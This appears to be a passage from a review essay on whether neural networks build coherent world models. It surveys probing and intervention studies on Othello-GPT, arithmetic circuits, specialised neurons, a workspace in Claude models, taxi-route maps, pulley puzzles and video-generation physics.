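Standard Othello-GPT learns only one game, so it can't show whether a network keeps a separate board for each set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move has to be next to one of the player's own discs. The same sequence of moves can therefore lead to different boards in different games.

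The networks represented the board in largely the same way for both games. When the researchers edited the board state in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other, the edits worked nearly as well as those made with the game's own probe. The representations differed mainly on squares where the rules were likely to conflict. A circuit in the middle layers represented which game was in progress, and steering it changed which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

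In a third test, the two games had identical rules, but one scrambled the names of the squares. The two sets of probe directions at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of one set in each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98. Randomly shuffled directions reached 0.68 after the same treatment, so only the gap between 0.68 and 0.98 counts as evidence of similarity.

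This is the most relevant of the Othello studies to integration, because the network could have kept two unconnected models but instead shared what the games had in common. However, the games were very similar, with the same 64 squares and the same three possible contents for each square. Physics and social life have no such common format, so the result provides little evidence about whether a network would connect what a person can see with what she believes.

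### Larger models and longer games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how information is arranged across a whole network. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello. On the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. With championship games, they were above 20 per cent.

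Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' activations after finding the linear mapping that best aligned each pair. Similarities ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. This is doubtful because these models had trained on only 20,000 games, and their next moves in random games were still illegal between 27 and 38 per cent of the time. Their activations could be similar because both models represent the board accurately, or because both have learned roughly which squares tend to be played late in a game. The 0.68 baseline in *MetaOthello* comes from a different kind of comparison, but it shows that alignment alone can produce a high score.

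Generating complete games can expose errors that a test of single moves misses. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 complete games, sampling each move from the network's probabilities. Of these, 885 were legal throughout, which implies an illegal move rate of roughly one in 500, or 0.2 per cent. The original test found a rate of 0.01 per cent, but it counted only the network's top choice.

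Cao and colleagues also tested whether the activations reflect the rules. They replaced a legal move with an illegal one and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart from the activations that followed. The probe was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe for the contents of squares, at the same layer, was right 99.4 per cent of the time. When the legality probe also had to identify which rule the move had broken, its accuracy fell to 78 per cent. The position of the discs is therefore easier to read from the activations than the rules governing them. The researchers did not test whether the network uses the information about legality.

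Training data also strongly affects how well a network tracks the board. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vafa and others, in which a network trained on championship Othello games accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A network trained on random games did not have this problem. Expert games follow familiar patterns, so a network can predict them fairly well without tracking every disc. The first probes had also read the board less accurately from the championship network than from the one trained on random games. Later training experiments on Othello and planetary orbits test this kind of inductive bias directly.

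### Places, dates and uncertain states

*From Tokens to States* reports that in 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of geographic space and calendar time in Llama-2, an ordinary language model. "Linear" here means that one weighted sum of the model's activations estimates a place's latitude and another estimates its longitude. Dates can be read out in the same way.

This finding extended the Othello result to natural language, but it is weaker evidence of a learned world model because some of the map may have come directly from word counts in the text. A city's location also stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas Othello-GPT has to update its board after every move. On Andreas's scale, the representation of cities is therefore a map rather than an orrery, which has moving parts.

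Later studies of language models have looked for information about text the models have yet to write. *From Tokens to States* describes work by Dong and others (2025), who found that activations at the end of a prompt encode general properties of the whole answer to come. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and others (2025), who found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, candidate rhyme words for the second line become active before it starts that line and influence the words that lead up to the rhyme. This limited form of planning concerns the text itself rather than the world it describes.

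In Othello, the moves determine the board completely, but in most real situations the evidence leaves several states possible. Shai and others (2024) studied networks trained on sequences from a hidden process, where each symbol gives only a clue to the hidden state. The best predictor of such a sequence keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and revises it after each symbol.

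A cat in a three-room flat gives a simple example. Every minute it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other rooms with probability 0.05. A sensor reports the right room with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. If $b(r)$ is the current probability that the cat is in room $r$, $T(r,s)$ the probability that it moves from $r$ to $s$, and $P(x \mid s)$ the probability of report $x$ when it is in room $s$, the new belief is

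$$b'(s) \propto P(x \mid s)\sum_r b(r)\,T(r,s)$$

Suppose all three rooms are equally likely at first and the sensor reports "kitchen". The probabilities become 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.1 each for the bedroom and bathroom. A minute later, before the next report, they are 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. If the sensor now reports "bedroom", they become about 0.375, 0.555 and 0.07. The kitchen remains far more likely than the bathroom because of the earlier report.

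Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with a corner for each room. Every possible history of reports leads to some point in the triangle, and for certain processes these points form a fractal-like pattern. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, Shai and others found that transformers trained on such processes represent the belief state linearly in their activations. A linear probe could recover this geometry even though the network was trained only on the symbols.

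Piotrowski and others (2025) then examined how a transformer computes these points. It can't apply the formula one symbol at a time, so it adds up small corrections from each earlier symbol, much as Othello-GPT adds up local rules. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) looks for similar belief states in poker, where the players can't see all the cards. In these small artificial worlds, researchers can work out the correct belief state themselves. Nobody can do this for an ordinary conversation, so the method is hard to apply directly to a chatbot.

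### What a probe can show

As in the earlier grammar example, a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. A high score also means less if the probe could have done nearly as well without a learned representation. One control is to probe an untrained network, which shows how much a probe can recover from a random mixture of the inputs. A stricter control gives the probe a task the network had no reason to learn, such as predicting labels assigned to the inputs at random. If the probe does nearly as well on that task, its accuracy probably comes from its own capacity to learn. This is less likely with simple probes, which is one reason the linear result for Othello-GPT persuaded people who were not persuaded by the non-linear one.

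A probe can also detect only the variables a researcher chooses to test. Li's team used linear probes to look for black and white pieces, got poor results, and concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. It did have one, but in terms of "mine" and "yours". *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes from this that a model's variables need not be the ones we expect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model. Researchers are more likely to miss a representation in a subject like social life, where they have no predefined set of variables like the board's 64 squares.

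### What interventions add

An intervention tests whether the information has an effect. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) adopt a criterion from recent philosophical work, under which an internal feature represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and the system uses it to perform its task well. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When researchers at Anthropic fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

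This shows that the feature affects the output, but such an extreme setting is weak evidence about the feature's ordinary role. The Othello edits are more informative because the researchers could predict exactly which moves should become legal and which should not. They still usually had to edit several layers. When they edited only one, the next layer sometimes restored the original disc, presumably because it still received unedited information about the game. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers and acknowledge that this may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

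A successful intervention also supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, with qualifications, that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it for prediction, but argues that calling this a world model doesn't establish any further kind of understanding. The network might reason well with the representation it has and still be unable to build a new one.

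The most useful intervention for testing integration would change one fact and check how different kinds of answers change. In the story of Mara's keys, a researcher would edit the model's record of whether the box is transparent, then check whether the model changes its answers about both what Mara can see and where she thinks her keys are. Researchers can't run this test on Othello-GPT because it gives only one kind of answer, a legal move. Language models answer both kinds of question, and researchers have begun to probe them for representations of other agents' beliefs.

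## How computation is divided inside a model

A model that tracks both physical objects, such as lids, and people's beliefs might use the same components for both or a separate set for each. Shared components are easier to look for in arithmetic, because one short procedure works for every sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched four language models for such a procedure and instead found many narrow rules.

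### How a language model subtracts

The models, which included Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible. They ran a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. Then they reran the original prompt, replacing one component's activation with the one saved from the other run. If the probability of 158 fell or that of 38 rose, the component mattered to the calculation.

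In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, copy the two numbers and the operator of an arithmetic problem to the final position. From layer 16 onwards, neurons at that position produce the answer. When researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with averages, the circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons in that layer, were enough.

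Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. Some are active when one of the two numbers or the result lies in a certain range, and others when it has certain digits or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. A few respond when the two numbers are equal, and some division neurons respond to a small set of unrelated results. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. It required only 60 per cent agreement between the prompts that activated a neuron most and those the rule predicted, so some neurons may follow their rules loosely.

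For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and the neuron raises the scores of numbers in that range. A second neuron might respond to results that end in 8, and a third to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Rules in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | yes | no | no | 1 |
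| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 188 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, although each rule alone also allows other numbers. The network adds the contributions of many such neurons, and the right answer usually gets the highest total.

Ablation experiments, which disable chosen components, support this account. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on sums the rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The drop was limited because other rules still supported the right answer. Disabling neurons from several applicable rules at once lowered accuracy much more. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

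The sums the model got wrong had, on average, more neurons whose rules applied than the sums it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. The researchers had expected mistakes to occur when too few rules applied. They also examined checkpoints from Pythia's training and found that it relied mostly on the rules from the first checkpoint with good arithmetic onwards, and did not switch to a general procedure like the one in the modular addition network.

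This is good evidence for a bag of heuristics, but the model's arithmetic could still be coherent. A rule about the range of a result and a rule about its last digit can't contradict each other if both are accurate, and the network combines them in a single set of scores, much as Othello-GPT combines its rules about the board. The operations also share parts, with an average overlap of 54 per cent between the important neurons for any two of them. These models also read a number like 226 as a single token, which makes column-by-column subtraction hard to learn. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read each digit separately might work differently.

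### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that conventional training generally produces this kind of disorder. They call this the Fractured Entangled Representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept. For instance, it might do arithmetic one way in calculus problems and another way in physics problems, so learning a better method for calculus would not improve its arithmetic in physics. A representation is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour in a picture also change the leaves behind her.

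The ideal is a "unified factored representation", in which each concept has one mechanism and independent concepts stay separate. Such a system would be both modular and integrated. Fracture would stop new information about the box from reaching every answer that depends on it.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network receives a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs its colour. Each neuron also has one value per pixel, so researchers can display it as a small picture and see how the network builds the whole image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers took a network that had evolved there to draw a skull and converted it to standard layers without changing its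 computation. They also used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, to train other networks to draw the same skull.

The evolved and trained networks produced the same image but represented it very differently. The evolved networks came close to the unified ideal, while the neurons of the trained networks were disorganized. When the researchers gradually varied the weights, they could change meaningful features of the image far more easily in the evolved networks.

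The symmetry of a skull image shows why this might happen. A neuron that computes a bell curve of horizontal position has the same value at equal distances to the left and right of the middle. If a network uses this neuron to draw both eye sockets, changing the neuron alters both. Another network could produce the same image pixel for pixel but draw each socket with a separate mechanism, so changing one mechanism would leave the skull lopsided. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that two representations can be indistinguishable by their outputs and still respond differently to an intervention.

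It is much less clear how far the result applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues draw the connection by analogy, comparing all the pixels in an image to all the answers a language model could give. They expect fracture to do the most harm where training examples are scarce, and they don't claim that every network trained by gradient descent must have it. They suspect that optimising for one fixed objective is a large part of the cause.

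Results from picture networks may not carry over to language models. A picture network is trained on every pixel of its tiny world, so it gains little by reusing a mechanism. A language model is trained on the same fact in many contexts and has limited capacity, which should favour reuse. The networks in *MetaOthello* also learned by gradient descent, yet they shared one board representation between two games. Beckmann and Queloz also note that when networks suddenly begin to generalise after a long period of memorising, their internal structure typically becomes simpler.

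The comparison also favours the evolved networks somewhat. Visitors kept whatever attractive images the networks happened to produce, without setting out to breed a skull, so the skull was an image that a tidy network could draw. Gradient descent then had to reproduce a target that came from a different process. The experiment shows convincingly that networks with identical behaviour can have very different representations, but it doesn't show how fractured the representations in any particular language model are.

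### Looking for specialised parts

Neuroscientists find specialised brain regions with a "localizer", a comparison between two conditions that differ mainly in the function of interest. People in a scanner might read sentences and then lists of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences are candidates for the language network. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes a dedicated language network in humans. Other studies have linked separate networks to reasoning about minds, reasoning about physical objects, and demanding formal tasks such as mathematics and logic.

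AlKhamissi and others (2025) applied the method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), AlKhamissi's team found language-selective units and showed that language tasks depended on them, but had mixed results for reasoning. Work on finer distinctions within language has also had some success. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating Llama-3's key neurons for adjectives changed 59.2 per cent of the model's adjective tags, while ablating random neurons changed 4.1 per cent. For nouns, the figures were 22.3 and 4.9 per cent.

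In a larger study, Han's team tested six open models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. Each task used pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. In one social task, Ali sees a candle either inside or outside the bakery, and the model has to say whether he believes the candle is in the bakery. In a physical task, a flashlight shines on either charcoal or a steel blade, and the model has to say whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light.

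For each neuron $i$, the researchers estimated its contribution to the task as

$$a_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each version of the prompt and $L$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two versions and the answer is sensitive to its activation. The team then took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and divided the number that two tasks shared by the number that appeared in either set. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

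To test whether the neurons mattered, the team took the top neurons for one task and, while the model performed a second task, replaced their activations with the values from the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
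|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for the social neurons was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a distinct social part is weaker than for the other three. The social tasks range from recognising embarrassment to judging who is whose boss, and perhaps no single mechanism handles them all.

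Shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the grouping. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by neuron overlap, the clusters matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clustering the tasks by the similarity of their prompts' sentences scored at most 0.39. They also tested GPT-2, an early model that can handle the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This second control is limited, though, because GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer for both versions of a prompt, so there was little for the method to detect.

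The overlap between domains is low but well above chance. Two sets of 2,000 neurons with an overlap of 3.0 per cent share about 117 neurons, whereas two random sets of that size from a model with two million neurons would share about two. When the team widened the selection to the top 5 per cent, the overlaps were 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them. The most important neurons are therefore fairly specialised, but the model uses a much larger number of other neurons for several domains.

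Designers can also impose specialisation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, mainly to save computation. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the experts need not correspond to subjects a person would recognise. In the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, AlKhamissi and others (2026) gave the experts specialisms modelled on the brain's networks. Han and colleagues report that this preserved reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer. Deliberately dividing a model therefore need not make it worse at reasoning, though the experts would still have to share their results for the model to stay coherent.

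### What ablation can establish

If disabling a set of neurons harms one task and spares another, the first task depends on those neurons in a way the second does not. The case for separate parts is stronger if disabling a different set harms the second task and spares the first. In one example from Han's team, Qwen2.5-32B answered a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. It made grammatical errors but got the physics right when the team disabled its language neurons, and it wrote good sentences with wrong conclusions when they disabled its physical neurons instead.

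The damage from an ablation depends heavily on the method. The study's main experiments inserted activations from a prompt with the opposite answer, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to their average values, the loss in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 14.9 to 1.8 points for physical reasoning and from 32.9 to 8.0 for formal reasoning. Losses were still larger within domains than between them, but the model could evidently still do most of the reasoning without these neurons. As with the arithmetic rules, other components can compensate for the missing ones, so a small loss doesn't prove that a component normally does nothing.

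Removing any few thousand neurons might harm a model's performance, so the choice of control matters too. In 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) therefore compares removing the units the localizer selects with removing random units and removing the units least active during the task. If removing the least active units did as much damage, the localizer would not have found units that matter more to the task than others.

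A more serious limitation is that these methods work by subtraction, so in the formula above, a neuron with the same activation on both versions of a prompt scores zero even if it is essential to the task. If two prompts differed only in whether the box was transparent, for example, a record that the keys are in the box would not show up. The study also measured neurons only at the last position before the answer, and it left out the attention heads that carry information between positions. It could easily miss a shared description of the scene, as well as the connections between the parts of the model that use it.

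Separate neurons are thus compatible with a shared world model. Disabling SHRDLU's syntax component, for example, would not have changed its record of the blocks. Han and colleagues expect the parts to interact, and give the example of a detective novel, where predicting the next word may require a reader to judge both a suspect's motive and whether a bullet could have come through the window.

### A shared workspace

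According to global workspace theory, specialised parts of the brain work in parallel, mostly in isolation, and a small selection of their results enters a common workspace that the other parts can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences, and their finding matters to coherence either way.

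The team searched for representations that a model could put into words. For a layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations $h$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at the same or any later position $t'$, and averaged this over positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Combining this matrix with the step that converts the model's final activations into word scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The researchers call the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe the "J-space". About 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The directions carry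 meaningful content only from roughly a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

In most of the tests, the researchers swapped one concept for another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" becomes active in the J-space although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" there, the answer changed to 6. Over 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

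The team also tested whether this small part of the activations affected the answer more than the rest did. They built a separate representation of each middle step and split it into a portion inside the J-space and a much larger portion outside. Swapping the inside portion changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the outside portion did so in 28 per cent. When they swapped the outside portion while holding the J-space fixed, the figure dropped to 6 per cent, so most of the outside portion's effect had also passed through the J-space.

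Another experiment tested whether the model uses the same representation in the J-space to answer different questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space and asked about the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to fit China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active in the J-space, so the model may keep some facts elsewhere, or in a form that the method can't read.

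A test with Spanish passages shows more clearly that the workspace isn't the model's only record. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace, the model's answers identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they prompted it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have had at least two records of the language, one for answering questions about it and one for routine writing, and the edit changed only the first. The two normally agree because they come from the same text. Still, the experiment produced the sort of contradiction that a fragmented model allows, and nothing in the network corrected it.

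Specialised parts of a model could form a coherent whole if they write their results into the workspace and read one another's results from it. Gurnee and colleagues found that workspace directions connect more widely to the weights of other components than other directions do, which fits this account. But they do not show that the processing outside the workspace consists of separate modules. Han's team found specialised neurons in different models and did not trace what passes between them. Nobody has combined the two methods to test whether neurons for physical reasoning write "visible" into the workspace and neurons for social reasoning then use it to work out what Mara believes.

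Even with such a connection, the parts would have to finish in the right order. A transformer passes through its layers once for each token, so the model must work out what Mara can see before it reaches the layers that work out what she believes. Claude Opus 4.5 does this kind of sequential work in short calculations. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the values 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the workspace at successively later layers. A longer chain of steps could need more layers than the model has, but a model can also write down intermediate results and read them back. When the team suppressed the most active J-space directions in Sonnet 4.5, its score on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

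## Behavioural tests of spatial and physical coherence

Researchers can also test for a coherent model by checking whether all of a system's outputs could describe the same world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with the streets of Manhattan. They used data on real taxi rides to generate routes, wrote each route as a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them, but the training data included only the labels of each route's two end points and the directions between them.

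The team trained networks on three sets of routes: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after the distances were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks.

Depending on the network, 96 to 99 per cent of routes between new pairs of end points were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations in at least 91 per cent of cases. By the standards of the first Othello studies, these results are enough to show that the networks had a map.

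Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw that map. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one fit a generated route. The map for the random-walk network included streets labelled north-west that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross the ones below. Occasional errors by a network with a good map could conceivably produce a similar result, so the team also drew a map from correct routes whose turns they had corrupted at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to Manhattan's real layout.

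### Same place, same options

Tests of the next move can miss this kind of incoherence. In a variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. The legal moves from two positions can be the same at first and differ only many moves later. The team's two metrics test for those later differences.

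In a simple example, a town has six corners in two rows, with 1, 2 and 3 above 4, 5 and 6. Every street is one-way and runs east or south. A taxi at corner 1 can reach corner 5 by driving east and then south, or south and then east. Either way, the only legal continuation is one block east. A network that allows "east, east" after the first route but not after the second treats corner 5 as two different places. The compression metric measures how often a network avoids this mistake across many pairs of routes that end in the same state.

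The distinction metric uses pairs of routes that end in different states. Taxis at corners 1 and 2 can both go east or south next, so a test of the next turn can't distinguish them. But "east, east", "east, south, east" and "south, east, east" are all legal from corner 1, and from corner 2 each of them runs off the map at the last turn. If a network rejects the first two from corner 2 but allows the third, it identifies two of the three real differences, so its recall is 2/3. Its precision is the fraction of the differences it identifies that are real.

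The table shows three of these measures for each network. The last column gives the share of routes that stayed legal when the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn at one step in ten.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction recall | Legal routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
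| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compression metric is strict, since a single discrepancy among the sampled continuations fails a pair. Low recall is also partly to be expected from a network trained on shortest routes, because it should give roundabout turns almost no probability, and the test treats any turn below 1 per cent as forbidden. But two routes to the same corner, with the same destination ahead, have the same shortest continuations, so a network that tracked its location accurately should have scored far higher than 0.10 on compression.

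In a harsher version of the detour test, the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. Routes in the shortest-route training set averaged about 40 tokens, so only about a third of journeys would include a detour. The share of legal routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent, so about a third of journeys failed, which suggests that the network hardly ever recovered from even one detour.

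The random-walk network was far more robust. Even with random turns at half of all steps, 97 per cent of its routes stayed legal. This network also produced the impossible map described above, so a system can have an incoherent map and still navigate very well. Its navigation suffered only under heavier disruption, with 51 per cent of routes staying legal when the lowest-ranked turn was forced at three steps in four.

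Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models with a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" describe the same seating, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, which tests whether a model treats such clues as equivalent. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the method applies to any system that can judge whether a statement is still possible.

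### Pulleys and repeated mistakes

A pulley system is a harder test of spatial reasoning because how it works depends on how its parts connect. Its mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight, so an advantage of 2 halves the force. Counting pulleys gives a rough estimate of the advantage, but an experimenter can easily make that estimate wrong by adding pulleys that only redirect the rope, which leave the advantage unchanged.

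Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave four language models 810 pulley diagrams, each five times, and asked for the mechanical advantage. The models received the diagrams as code in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, rather than as images. The diagrams varied in the number of redirecting pulleys and in irrelevant details such as rope thickness and ceiling height, and they contained loose parts that did not belong to any pulley system.

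The right answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. GPT-4o got 26.1 per cent right, and the other three models, including Claude 3 Opus, got between 23 and 24 per cent. The models' estimates still rose with the true value, which explained 42 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's average estimates. The number of pulleys predicted the estimates best, while rope thickness and ceiling height had no significant effect. Once Robertson and Wolff accounted for the other features of the diagrams, the true value helped predict the estimates only for GPT-4o. The models mostly counted pulleys, but left out the loose ones.

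Two further experiments tested whether the models registered how the parts were connected. In the first, the models had to tell a working system from one with the same parts in random places. They did this well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.8. In the second, the parts of the false system were properly connected but passed no force to the weight, and the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give.

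The contrast between the two results is informative because the code is equally hard to read in both tests. A model can reject a jumble just by detecting ropes that end in mid-air. It has to trace the force from the hand to the weight to reject a well-connected dummy, and these models apparently didn't. However, there were only 30 pairs of diagrams, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

Wrong answers can reveal more about coherence than right ones. If a model places Lisbon and Madrid correctly, its answers will agree however it stores their locations, because they all match the truth. If it has a single map with Lisbon too far north, the same error should appear when it lists cities by latitude, compares their hours of daylight or plans a drive. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, looked for such repeated errors in GPT-4o. It made the same mistakes when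 they reworded a prompt or translated it into another language. But its answers often disagreed when substantially different prompts relied on the same underlying information.

The agreement across languages counts against one of Manheim's worries about language models, that every wording triggers its own rule. A fragmented model would produce the disagreement across kinds of question, but this disagreement could also arise if some kinds of question require more reasoning, which adds errors even when the stored fact is the same.

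### Physical laws in generated video

Video generators seem a natural place to look for learned physics, since they have to show what happens next. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether these generators learn physical laws from video alone. They built a simulator in which simple 2D shapes move and collide according to classical mechanics, which gave them as much training video as they wanted. They then had the trained generators continue a scene from its first frames.

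The generators predicted motion essentially perfectly when the test scenes came from the same range as the training scenes. When the test scenes combined familiar elements in new ways, predictions improved measurably with more data and larger models. The generators failed on scenes outside the training range.

When the generators failed, they imitated the closest training example rather than applying a rule. Colour counted most towards closeness, followed by size, speed and shape, in that order. Suppose the training videos contain slow red balls and fast blue ones, and the test shows a fast red ball. The generator may treat it as a slow red ball, because colour outranks speed. Colour plays no part in the laws of motion, so this is good evidence that the generators had learned something other than those laws. Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling up is not enough for a video generator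 to discover physical laws, which bears on the later debate over adding physics by design.

Their systems were small worlds of circles and squares, but later work with richer scenes suggests the same conclusion. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tests a video model that predicts the effects of actions such as pushing a rope or pouring water. The model did very well in familiar conditions and consistently worse in unfamiliar ones, for example with four or more cubes on the table. The decline was largest for deforming objects, particles and complicated controls.

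It is hard to tell whether released generators also copy the nearest case, because many of their videos are unusable. *PhysWeep* (2026) set out to test this, but in 110 attempts at pendulum frequencies outside the chosen range, the generator LTX-Video produced only one clip that passed the benchmark's checks. One clip is too few to determine which wrong rule a generator follows, if any.

The scenes most relevant to integration are those in which one law takes over from another. For example, a ball rolls off a table, falls, and hits a block, and its speed at the edge determines where it lands. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that such scenes are generally harder for video models than scenes with a single law, and attributes this to difficulty in carrying the state from one stage to the next. That may be right, but these scenes would be harder even without that difficulty, because errors accumulate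 across stages. If a generator gets each of two stages right 70 per cent of the time, independently, it will get both right only 49 per cent of the time. Only a score below 49 per cent would then suggest a problem with carrying the state between stages.

*Principia* (2026) compares objects within one scene, so it doesn't need to measure exact speeds. In one generated video, a solid cylinder correctly rolled down ahead of a hollow one. In others, two blocks that should have behaved differently travelled equal distances. In another, the heavier block correctly stretched a spring further, but the spring turned into a different object. The benchmark also tested models that answer questions about images, and larger versions of Qwen and Gemini did no better than smaller ones.

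### Comparing generated video with real experiments

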